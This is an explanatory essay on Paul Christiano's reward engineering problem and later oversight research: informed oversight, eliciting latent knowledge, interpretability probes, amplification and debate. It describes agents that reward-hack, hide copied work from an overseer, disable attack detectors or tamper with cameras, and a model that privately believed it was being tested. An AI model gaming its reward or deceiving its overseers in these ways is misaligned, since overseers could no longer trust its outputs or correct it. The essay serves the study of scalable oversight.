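# Paul Christiano's "The Reward Engineering Problem" and its place in alignment research

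## The problem the essay states

"The Reward Engineering Problem" is an essay by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *AI alignment topics*, he defines alignment as building AI systems that robustly advance human interests. One step in training such a system is working out how much to reward it for what it has just done. Christiano asks how to do this so that a system that learns to earn high rewards also learns to behave well. He published the essay in May 2016 on his blog about AI control, his name for alignment at the time. In January 2019 he republished it on the Alignment Forum, a site for research discussion, as part of *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence of posts he had begun on 29 October 2018.

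Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, gives the examples of chess and Go agents, which earn reward for winning. A factory robot might earn it for assembling parts correctly. Nobody has to show the agent how to do the task. Some researchers think that any goal can be expressed as a reward. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in the university lecture *Reinforcement Learning*, present this view as the "reward hypothesis", which holds that what we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal.

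Even if that is true, someone still has to choose the reward. OpenAI once trained an agent on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's points. The agent learned to score highly by repeatedly circling some targets that gave points, without finishing the race. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists this kind of failure, called reward hacking, among five practical research problems. A better reward for a racing game could refer to the finish line, but Christiano is interested in open-ended tasks, where there is no simple goal to write down.

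### The setup

An agent, A, interacts with an environment for one episode, producing a transcript, τ, of what it did. An evaluation procedure turns τ into a reward r between 0 and 1, and training pushes A toward whatever earns the most reward. To make the problem feasible, Christiano gives the trainer an overseer, H, a second agent that is "smarter" than A and makes "good" decisions. While evaluating τ, the trainer may call on H any number of times and use any other tools. The problem is to evaluate τ so that A's optimal strategy is also to make good decisions.

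In notation that is not Christiano's, R is the evaluation procedure and π is a policy, meaning a rule by which A chooses its actions. Training looks for the π that maximizes the expected value of R(τ). A solution is an R, built from calls to H, whose maximizing policy makes good decisions. Christiano keeps "smarter" and "good" in quotation marks and defines neither. The requirement is that if A learns to get a high reward, then we should be happy with how A behaves. It does not cover whether training produces an agent that pursues the reward.

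Training A is useful even though H is already available and better, because H may be far too slow or expensive to use for every decision, while A is cheap to run.

Christiano also acknowledges that evaluation by H may take too many resources to implement as it stands. He treats this as a separate problem for semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from many episodes but see a reward in only a few of them. If it works well enough, a resource-intensive overseer becomes practical. Christiano later wrote that if the overseer takes ten times the resources of the agent, training has to compute rewards less than a tenth as often as it runs the agent.

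He also sets aside rare catastrophes, mistakes so bad that even one is unacceptable. A good reward alone does not rule these out, because an agent that fails disastrously once in a million episodes can still have an excellent average. Christiano treats "learning with catastrophes" as a separate topic, to be combined with reward engineering in a working system. Amodei and colleagues, including Christiano, similarly distinguish accidents caused by a wrong objective from those caused by an objective that is impractical to evaluate often.

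The essay assumes that the judge is smarter than the system being judged. Much of the later research on supervising AI starts from the opposite worry, that humans will have to judge the work of a superhuman machine. Rohin Shah explained the essay's assumption in the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, an issue that summarized the republished essay. People could use AI tools to compute the reward, and the team of human and AI could then be smarter than the AI in training. Shah ties this to iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal to combine copies of a model into a stronger overseer, train the next model from that overseer, and repeat. In that scheme, H is the combined group and A is the next model.

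This is a large assumption, and the essay does not explain how to build such an H. The assumption sets aside the problem of human judges not being smart enough in order to isolate another difficulty. Christiano claims that even a smarter judge can evaluate an action wrongly, because A may know things about its own action that H does not.

### Where the name comes from

Christiano took the term "reward engineering" from the AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey. Dewey's paper "Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle" appeared in AAAI's *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*, a collection of papers from a symposium at Stanford on 24–26 March 2014. The principle is that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult.

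Christiano first used the term "reward engineering" more loosely, in a short blog note copied to the Arbital wiki as *Reward engineering*. The note describes a style of machine learning research that replaces a hard-to-optimize objective with a learned stand-in. One of his examples is temporal difference learning, where a system learns to predict the distant future by predicting what its own prediction will be tomorrow. Another is the generative adversarial network, which is meant to produce samples that resemble some body of data and is trained to do so by fooling a second network that tries to tell real samples from fakes. Christiano doubted whether the techniques made this "a really a distinct category of research", but thought it a useful place to look for problems relevant to AI control. The copy that OliviaSchaefer posted as *Reward engineering* (2016) links to Dewey's paper and is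 timestamped 24 January, about four months before the essay.

The cost of human feedback is central to the January note. People's judgments are what we care about, but they are expensive, so one of Christiano's proposals is to train a model to predict them and use its predictions instead. In the May essay, the trainer can have as many judgments as it likes, and the question is whether they are the right thing to reward. Readers who give the term its January meaning will therefore misunderstand the essay.

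Outside alignment, "reward engineering" has an even broader meaning. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications (2024)* uses it for many techniques, including writing reward functions from scratch and having other algorithms design them. A textbook chapter from the AI safety centre CeSIA cites Christiano for the term, then treats it as a synonym for reward design in general. This fairly reflects how people use the term, but it leaves out the overseer H and therefore the specific question Christiano posed.

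### Why Christiano singled this problem out

Christiano put the essay in part four of the sequence, "What needs doing", directly after "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment", which divides alignment work into three research directions. Robustness, or reliability, means getting a system to behave acceptably on all inputs, including rare ones and ones unlike its training data. Oversight, or reward learning, means finding a training objective close enough to what people want. Amplification means improving on the judgments people can make unaided, so that human ability does not limit the quality of the training signal.

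The same post requires a solution to be secure, competitive, and scalable. A secure solution holds up when an adversary or a powerful optimizer searches for its weak points. A competitive one produces systems about as capable and as cheap as those built without regard to alignment, since otherwise developers have a reason to build those instead. A scalable one keeps working as AI improves, without fresh alignment research for each new generation. The aim is to find a solution that would clearly suffice, and to relax the requirements only if a fundamental obstacle appears. Shah found the requirements very hard to meet and doubted that a good outcome strictly depends on them.

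In the sequence, reward engineering falls under oversight. The next two posts in part four, "Capability amplification" and "Learning with catastrophes", cover amplification and robustness. The 2016 text does not mention these three directions, and its own case for the problem is a few sentences at the end.

Christiano first claims that the problem is unavoidable. If we cannot solve it in practice, he writes, it "seems unlikely that we will be able to train robustly beneficial RL agents". He also believes that a solution would be useful well beyond reinforcement learning, because it could be built into an approach to the whole value alignment problem. Finally, he thinks that the problem is tractable today, through both theory and experiments, and he is optimistic about understanding it much better within a few years.

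These are brief statements of judgment, and the essay leaves the second to "my next few posts". The Alignment Newsletter explains that capability amplification would turn an existing agent into a better but slower one, and reward engineering would let the better one train a fast successor, so the two together might yield a powerful aligned system. The leverage Christiano hopes for therefore depends on amplification working too. The claim of necessity covers only agents trained by reinforcement learning, and critics have based objections on its omission of other ways to build AI.

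### The straightforward parts

The follow-up post "Thoughts on reward engineering", which opens part five of the sequence, separates difficulties that Christiano thinks people know how to approach from ones for which nobody has a workable method. He simplifies the setting to an agent that takes a single action, a, and an overseer who works out the reward R(a) case by case. This is easier than the designer's usual task of writing a fast general rule, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

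Christiano calls six problems of reward design straightforward: long time horizons, inconsistent and unreliable judgments, normative uncertainty, widely varying rewards, sparse rewards and complex rewards. The resulting learning tasks may still be very hard.

Long time horizons are a problem because the results of a decision may take forty years to appear, which is too long to wait during training. Christiano sees no real alternative to a reward that includes the overseer's own forecast of the long-term consequences and judgment of how good they would be. The trainer can first execute the action and show the overseer its short-term effects, but the agent's competence still depends on the overseer's skill at forecasting.

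Christiano responds to inconsistent human judgments by changing the form of the reward. People cannot assign reliable numbers to outcomes. To judge whether a cup of coffee would be good for Alice, an overseer could estimate how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it and if she does not, then subtract. Both estimates are large, noisy numbers, and the difference between them is tiny. If, to use invented figures, each estimate is off by about 5 points on a 100-point scale and the coffee adds a tenth of a point, the errors of two independent estimates combine to √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. That is seventy times the effect, so an agent trained on this reward would mostly be learning noise. The overseer would need about 5,000 pairs of estimates to reduce the error to the size of the effect.

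Christiano proposes that the overseer compare the two actions directly. The overseer supplies a number C(a, a′) for how much better a is than a′, and the function must be antisymmetric, so that C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). The overseer can then think about what the coffee changes, perhaps an hour of alertness and a worse night's sleep, and ignore the rest of Alice's year. Christiano hopes that the error will then depend on how different the actions are, and so will not overwhelm the difference being measured, but he gives no evidence that human errors behave this way.

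A comparison needs two actions, so training becomes a game between two agents that each propose an action, a and a′. One agent receives the reward C(a, a′) and the other receives C(a′, a). The game is zero-sum, and training aims to reach its equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone.

The game gives sensible results even when the overseer's preferences are circular. Suppose the overseer prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, each by one point, and prefers all three to ditch water by one point. No reward function R can reproduce these preferences, because it would need R(tea) > R(coffee) > R(juice) > R(tea). The game still has an equilibrium, in which each agent proposes tea, coffee and juice with probability one third each. Against that mixture, each of the three drinks earns zero on average, while ditch water loses a point every time,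 so neither agent proposes it. In general, Christiano says, the agent at equilibrium will not do anything "unambiguously worse than another option it could think of".

This guarantee is modest, because it does not cover better options that neither agent thinks of and it assumes the overseer's comparisons are right. In many environments, only one of the two actions can be taken (Alice either drinks the coffee or does not), so the overseer has to guess what the other would have led to. The guess adds variance, though Christiano notes that reinforcement learning algorithms already have to handle variance of this kind.

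The game doesn't specify a unit for C, and the choice matters when the agent is unsure what the overseer values, a problem called normative uncertainty. Christiano suggests a fixed unit, such as a dollar in the user's bank account. If a one-in-ten chance of replacing one action with the other is worth a dollar to the user, the difference between the actions is ten dollars. But the overseer might come to think dollars are worthless. Measured in dollars, every decision in that possible world would be enormously important, and the agent would act mainly for the sake of that world. Christiano therefore prefers a unit whose value stays fairly stable across possibilities, such as a basket that includes a minute of the user's time and a small share of the day's income.

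Rewards vary widely when one decision is worth a cent and another $10,000. If the large ones are rare, the trainer can show them to the agent more often and scale their rewards down by the same factor, so a decision shown a hundred times as often has its reward divided by a hundred. This keeps the total correct and the individual rewards similar in size. It does not create new experience, however, and Christiano says nobody really knows how to handle decisions that are both very rare and very important.

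When rewards are sparse, nearly every action is equally bad. For example, almost any string of characters is a worthless email, so an agent that starts with random strings gets no clue about how to improve. The usual solution is reward shaping, which adds extra rewards for promising behaviour. Christiano accepts this practice but wants to treat the extra rewards as temporary hints and phase them out during training, so that the definition of the task doesn't change.

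Christiano argues that a reward capturing all our preferences would be far too complicated to write down, so it will have to be learned. Simple proxies may help the agent, but they won't replace the learned reward. He proposes that an imperfect reward is good enough if it captures our preferences "for all that the agent can tell". This means that when two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent can't predict which of them we would prefer.

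Meeting that standard requires an overseer who knows whatever the agent knows about the quality of its action. Christiano calls this problem informed oversight and lists it first in an appendix on harder problems. The next problem is capability amplification. Once the reward contains the overseer's forecasts and values, the agent's reasoning about the long term can be no better than the overseer's. If the overseer is a human, training will only produce human-level judgment on such questions, so something other than this training has to improve the overseer.

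The last of the harder problems is reward hacking, which Christiano also treats as a security problem. A powerful agent may find actions that exploit any flaw in the reward. The overseer can inspect an action before it is executed, but this does not stop attacks that the overseer fails to recognize or attacks that do their damage during inspection. Christiano's main reason for hope is an overseer who is smarter than the attacking agent and has some access to its thought process. The 2016 setup assumes that the overseer is smarter but leaves open how the overseer would get this access.

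## Why a smarter judge can still reward the wrong behaviour

The essay considers three ways of using H to reward A. In direct supervision, H rates A's behaviour, or compares two behaviours, and the rating is the reward. In imitation learning, H does the task itself and A earns reward for behaving like H. In inverse reinforcement learning, the trainer infers from H's behaviour what H is trying to achieve, and rewards A for achieving it. Christiano calls all three promising, but each has problems when A knows something about its action that H doesn't.

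### Direct supervision

Direct supervision by a smarter judge should work if H knows everything A knows and H's rating of an action, B, is H's best estimate of the action's real quality, U. H will still make errors, but A can't predict them, because H would already have used any information that predicts them to correct the rating. In symbols, E[B | I] = E[U | I], where I is everything A knows. The action with the highest expected rating is therefore also the one with the highest expected quality, so A can do no better than to try to act well.

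H can be smarter than A and still not know everything A knows. A has just run the computation that produced the action, and that computation is evidence about the action, but H may see only the result.

Christiano gives the example of an agent that has to draw a picture where originality matters. The agent copies an existing picture and changes a few details. It needs to look at only one picture to do this, but H can't detect the copying without considering every picture the agent might have used. H can therefore be a much better artist and critic than the agent and still give the copy a high rating.

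A might also find an action that exploits one of H's biases or blind spots. Christiano hopes that such attacks succeed only when H doesn't know how A chose the action. If so, whatever reveals the copying would also reveal these attacks.

The general difficulty is the informed oversight problem, which Christiano had described in March 2016, two months before the essay. Arbital's *Informed oversight* illustrates it with puzzles whose answers are easy to produce but hard to check. In one, A solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and hands over only part of its answer. H can solve the puzzle too, but will mostly find different solutions, so H can't tell whether the fragment belongs to any complete solution. In another, A should produce cat pictures with no hidden messages. H can't detect the messages, so H has to give every cat picture the same score.

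Another example uses a hash function, which turns any string into a random-looking one and is practically impossible to reverse. A should output a random string, and the output is bad if A made it by hashing a short string x with a fixed prefix. The two kinds of output look the same to H.

An invented extension of this example shows how little extra intelligence may help. Suppose that an output must also pass a public test, which only one random string in 2²⁰ passes, so an honest agent has to try about a million strings. Suppose also that a trick can turn any 160-bit x into a passing but bad output in a single step. To rule out the trick by brute force, H would have to try 2¹⁶⁰ values of x, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. In the time A needs for the honest search, an overseer a million times as fast as A could try 2⁴⁰ of them, or one in 2¹²⁰. H has to rate the honest output and the bad one equally,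 so A can get the same reward with a millionth of the work.

However, H could settle the matter in a single step if it could read x out of A's computation, so Christiano's first response is transparency, which means letting H see how A arrived at its action. This is simple if A uses an attention mechanism, a component that selects which inputs to draw on, because the trainer can tell H which painting A looked at. It is much harder if A memorized the painting during training, because the copy is then spread through the network's millions of numbers.

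### Paying for explanations

For the harder cases, Christiano suggests training A to explain its actions in whatever way most helps H evaluate them. An agent that draws pictures might point out similarities between its drawing and the pictures it trained on. The obvious way to encourage this is to make the reward B + λ·Info, where Info measures how much H learns about the action from the explanation and λ is the weight on informativeness.

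A's two goals now conflict, because honest information will sometimes lower the rating. In the following invented scores, the hidden copy gets a slightly higher rating than the original picture because A copied a good painting. The original has a low Info score because there is little to disclose about it.

| A's behaviour | B | Info | Reward if λ = 0.5 | Reward if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
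| Copy, with the source hidden | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Copy, with the source disclosed | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.20 |

No value of λ makes A draw an original picture, though H would prefer one with full information. When λ is below 0.75, A does best by copying and hiding it. Above 0.75, A does best by copying and confessing, because confessing earns A more than it loses in rating. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders also locates the problem in cases where a good explanation lowers H's evaluation of the action.

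A comment on the Arbital page points out that in the Sudoku example, A can prove its answer is good by showing the full solution, and it is easy to give A a reason to do so. In the other example, there is a short proof when a picture contains a hidden message, but A has no reason to provide it, and there is no short proof that a picture contains no message. Realistic decisions have many arguments on both sides, so the commenter asks how to draw out the arguments against a decision. Debate gives that job to a second AI system, which is rewarded for winning the argument.

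### Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

Imitation learning can fail when A is unable to do what H does, even though it seems to avoid the need for ratings. In the essay's example, H builds a block tower by stacking the blocks quickly, and the tower stays up 99% of the time. A is clumsier, and its tower always falls when it stacks quickly. A should stack slowly, but H never stacks slowly and does fail 1% of the time, so an imitator is more likely to stack quickly and fail.

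H could demonstrate a slower method, but finding one that A can carry out may require a deep understanding of A's limits and be much harder than building the tower. Christiano had proposed a procedure called "meeting halfway", in which a second network learns to tell H's behaviour from A's, and H uses the network's output to act more like A. He was not at all sure it could work.

Even when A is capable enough, the copied picture causes the same difficulty as before. The most plausible method Christiano knew of was the generative adversarial network, in which a second network, the discriminator, tries to work out whether A or H made a picture, and A earns its reward by fooling it. H's pictures are all original, but a discriminator that can't recognize a disguised copy will accept one. Transparency doesn't help, because seeing A's internal state would reveal to the discriminator who made the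 picture.

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar pair of difficulties. If the overseer H always builds a perfect tower quickly, H's behaviour provides no evidence about how H would trade height against stability, a choice the agent A may have to make. The trainer could ask H, but would then need a model of how H's statements relate to H's goals, which is much more complicated than fitting a goal to behaviour.

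Christiano considers the other difficulty more serious. If the trainer infers a function that takes a transcript and returns a reward, the function is a direct supervisor and, like H, has access to the picture but not the copying. The function could instead take possible states of the world, as A represents them. It would then treat a copied picture as copied because A's model of the world includes the copying. But this works only for agents that plan with an explicit model of the world, and he did not know whether the most effective reinforcement learning systems would have one.

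Christiano concluded that direct supervision looks more promising unless someone finds a way around this problem. Shah agreed in a comment on the republished essay, and called the gap between what A and H know the strongest argument that alignment needs transparency. Shah found the case against the two alternatives especially strong because Christiano makes it while granting that H is smarter than A.

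### Rejecting what the judge does not understand

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, asked in a comment on the Alignment Forum why H couldn't avoid this problem simply by giving a low rating to any action whose rationale it doesn't understand. This would limit A to actions H can understand, but amplification could raise that limit later.

Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that this may be an important part of how people act intelligently. If an overseer rejects all such actions, the resulting system loses their benefits and won't be competitive with one whose developers were less strict. Amplification may not solve this, because by the time H can understand one of these actions, A may be able to find better ones that H still can't follow. In an interview, he described an AI that recommends a design for a particle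 accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently rule out a large class of useful proposals.

Dai then asked why H couldn't judge by results, since H can see that an action works without knowing why. Christiano answered that this reopens the gap. Suppose a trainer wants A to protect a computer network and rewards it whenever there is no sign of an attack. A searches for actions that will lead the trainer to conclude that no attack happened, such as disabling the attack detectors.

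Dai also suggested giving H A's training data. Christiano thought this was a reason to believe the problem might be solvable, but not a solution. Training adjusts A's parameters until they capture many patterns in the data, and nothing guarantees that H will find them all by studying the same data.

Christiano also questioned what it means to accept only actions that H understands, which is a problem for Dai's rule even if a less capable system is acceptable. Any action could have many consequences that H understands and many that it doesn't, and H can't rule out the ones it doesn't understand. He added that H can hardly avoid relying on the fact that similar actions have worked before, and this reasoning exposes H to the same risk even if it doesn't wait for results.

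In another thread, Dai raised a problem that full knowledge of A's thinking might not solve. Training favours whatever earns a high reward, so it could produce an agent whose line of thought happens to trigger a flaw in H's evaluation, even if the agent doesn't know about the flaw and never plans to exploit H. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that training changes a model gradually, so a strengthened copy of an earlier version could check each new one for developing attacks. He acknowledged that how the copy would recognize them was "still a very open question".

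### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano returned to the problem five years later, without assuming a smarter overseer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get a model to report facts that it has worked out but that its human judges can't see. They note that many researchers had described similar problems over the previous decade.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show for a given sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would like. The actions may be far too complicated for anyone to follow, and some of them replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while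 the video still looks fine. Yet the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering to predict what the camera would show afterwards.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the AI learns to defeat them. Instead, they add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay honest in cases they can't check.

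That hope may fail, because two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. In the simple cases both are right. When a robber has taken the diamond but the camera still shows it in the vault, the translator reports that it is gone and the simulator reports that it is still there. If the people labelling the training data ever make a mistake, training will even favour the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

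A reporter of this kind would leave H with its original problem, because the reporter's answers would be one more output that looks good to H. The argument shows only that this could happen. Christiano and colleagues reason about an idealized predictor and reject any training strategy for which they can imagine a plausible failure. They thought training might well produce an honest reporter naturally, but wanted a method that did not depend on this. They expected significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear account of why the problem is hard.

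### Reading a model's internal activity

By 2026, researchers had tools that translate some of a model's internal activity into text. They wanted these tools partly because models' written reasoning was becoming a poorer guide to what the models were doing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

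In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models. The first turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into a written description. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. A description gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. The reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

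Unlike the SmartVault reporter's training, this training bases its reward on the activations themselves, so it gives the describer no direct reason to reproduce a human judge's mistakes. But it doesn't directly reward true statements either, and the descriptions sometimes contain false details. The general theme is usually right, but a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions.

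The tool revealed things that the transcripts did not. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The descriptions also indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. Nobody can check such a belief directly, but signs of it were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

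Copying a picture and hiding the fact is a form of reward hacking, and here too there is some evidence that the relevant knowledge can be detected. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, can detect it with little enough compute to run in real time. If H used a probe to set rewards, though, the probe would become part of the evaluation, and training could favour hacks that it misses.

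Karvonen, Ong and colleagues got less encouraging results in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), which tested whether such tools help explain why a model behaved as it did. They collected unexpected behaviours, such as a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names, then edited the prompt and measured whether the behaviour changed. AI agents had to predict the result. Agents that could use one of three activation-reading tools, including the natural language autoencoder, did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools' output usually described both the behaviour and its possible cause, but almost never a causal link between them.

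Most of these behaviours were simple, and the transcript usually already showed the relevant facts. In the case of the copied picture, however, H doesn't see the important fact, so the tools could still help there despite the negative result. Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless advise treating any causal claim based on these tools as only suggestive.

Informed oversight requires access to everything A knows about how good its action is, but interpretability researchers have been adopting more limited goals. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, from seeking a full account of how networks work to doing research that could help within 6 to 18 months.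 Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

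## Building the smarter judge through amplification and debate

Tools that read A's internal activity might give H more information about A's action, but they don't make H smarter than A. Someone training the most capable system in the world has no more capable system to judge it. Christiano's plan is to build the overseer from a person and several copies of the model before A.

### Iterated amplification

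*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The comparison is too hard for the current model, so a person breaks it into easier questions, such as which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. Separate copies of the model answer these questions, and the person weighs the answers and reaches a conclusion. The person and the copies together are the overseer H. Training then teaches the next model, A, to answer the original question on its own. In the next round, copies of A replace the old copies, and the person can ask them harder questions.

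The first model answers at random, so the team is no better than the person alone. After that, the method only requires the team to do somewhat better than a single copy of the model. If the person always asks three subquestions, then ten rounds after the model has learned to answer as the person would alone, it approximates a tree with 59,049 (3¹⁰) questions at the bottom. No team in this process has more than one person and three copies.

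Errors can also multiply. Say an answer is right only when all three subanswers are right. If the copies are right 99% of the time, the team is right 97% of the time on questions one level harder. If each new model exactly matches its team, accuracy falls to 44% after four levels. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that errors are independent and that the person never notices an inconsistency.

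Reward engineering becomes relevant when the team trains A. The simplest method is supervised learning, in which A learns to predict the team's answers. Christiano and his co-authors suspect that in many important applications, A would instead be trained by reinforcement learning to maximize a reward function derived from the team. The team's evaluation is then A's reward, as in the essay. However, the team's extra intelligence doesn't give it A's knowledge. If A reproduces an existing picture, the copies of the old model on the team may not know which one.

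Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written algorithm split up the questions in place of a person. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, and needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The experiment showed that the cycle can be stable without an external source of correct answers. It used no rewards, and it could not show whether people can break up real problems this way. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei described their research on amplification, debate and human feedback as preliminary.

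Leike and colleagues (2018) make a similar proposal, recursive reward modeling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. It starts with a reward model, a program that learns from a user's feedback to predict how the user would rate behaviour. Agents trained with this model then help the user evaluate the next agent. Because these agents help produce the reward, the scheme is a form of direct supervision, unlike the 2018 amplification experiment, in which the team produced answers for the next model to learn.

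### Debate

Amplification relies on a person to think of the right subquestions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI system to search for weak points in the first one's answer. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains only by beating the other. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

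In a debate about where to go on vacation, one agent might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first agent points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because each agent chooses the point most likely to win, the judge doesn't have to think of the passport and the agents don't have to list every consideration.

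The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, an agent's best strategy is to be honest. Irving and his co-authors treat it as an empirical question, but they show how it could hold in mathematics. Suppose an agent states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. It must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and the opponent says which. The agents split that half in the same way, and after 100 steps they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add some counts and test one number for primality, instead of testing about 10³⁰.

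Irving and his co-authors proved that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who only checks a single agent's answer can decide problems in NP, which is widely believed to be a smaller class. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes.

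Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, could see only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest agent and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest agent on 88.9% of the images. The agents couldn't lie about the pixels, so the setting favored the honest agent.

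Debate can also avoid the conflict in rewarding A for explaining itself. A has no reason to reveal that it copied a picture if this lowers its rating, but its opponent earns a reward for producing the original. The judge then only has to compare two pictures instead of searching through all of them. The opponent must still know which picture A copied. Training both agents as one network gives them the same memories, but A may have used something the opponent doesn't think of. Irving and his co-authors therefore suggest letting each agent see the other's activations, which would make intentional lies easy to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute. In the hash example, an opponent that could read the short string x from A's activations could show it to the judge, who would need to compute only one hash.

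### The essay's influence and the term "scalable oversight"

Christiano's sequence includes the essay in a part about filling in "some of the black boxes in iterated amplification", which is the best evidence that it belongs to this line of work. Christiano co-wrote both the amplification and debate papers, but neither cites the essay. Irving and his co-authors say they found debate while trying to understand amplification better, so debate is at least indirectly connected to Christiano's earlier work. Recursive reward modeling resembles the essay's setup, but that alone does not show that the essay influenced it.

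Researchers now group these methods under "scalable oversight", a term whose meaning has changed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Christiano co-wrote a month after the essay, used it mainly for the problem of feedback that takes too much time to give often. Its example is a cleaning robot whose owner could judge its work well by inspecting the office for a few hours, but can't do so for every training example. The robot has to learn from signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether there is visible dirt. The discussion draws heavily on another of Christiano's blog posts, about semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

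By 2022, researchers were using "scalable oversight" to refer to the problem of a difference in ability between evaluator and model. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes it as an attempt to "empower a less capable evaluator to oversee a more capable model". It cites both the 2016 paper and a 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues, which studied whether non-experts could use a model to match experts. Christiano's essay assumes both problems are solved, but the gap in knowledge he studies can remain even then.

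### Testing debate with people and models

Early tests of debate with people gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates about a long story did not significantly help judges answer questions about it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same set of questions and found that debate did help. Their judges couldn't read the story at all, but they could question the debaters and continue the debate until they were ready to decide. The debaters could quote the story, so part of the benefit may have come from showing judges evidence they lacked.

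In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate when the judge could see everything relevant. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had the proposer defend its solution without a critic. The researchers scored the judge's verdicts using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions.

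| Task | Debating model | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the agent for producing it. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

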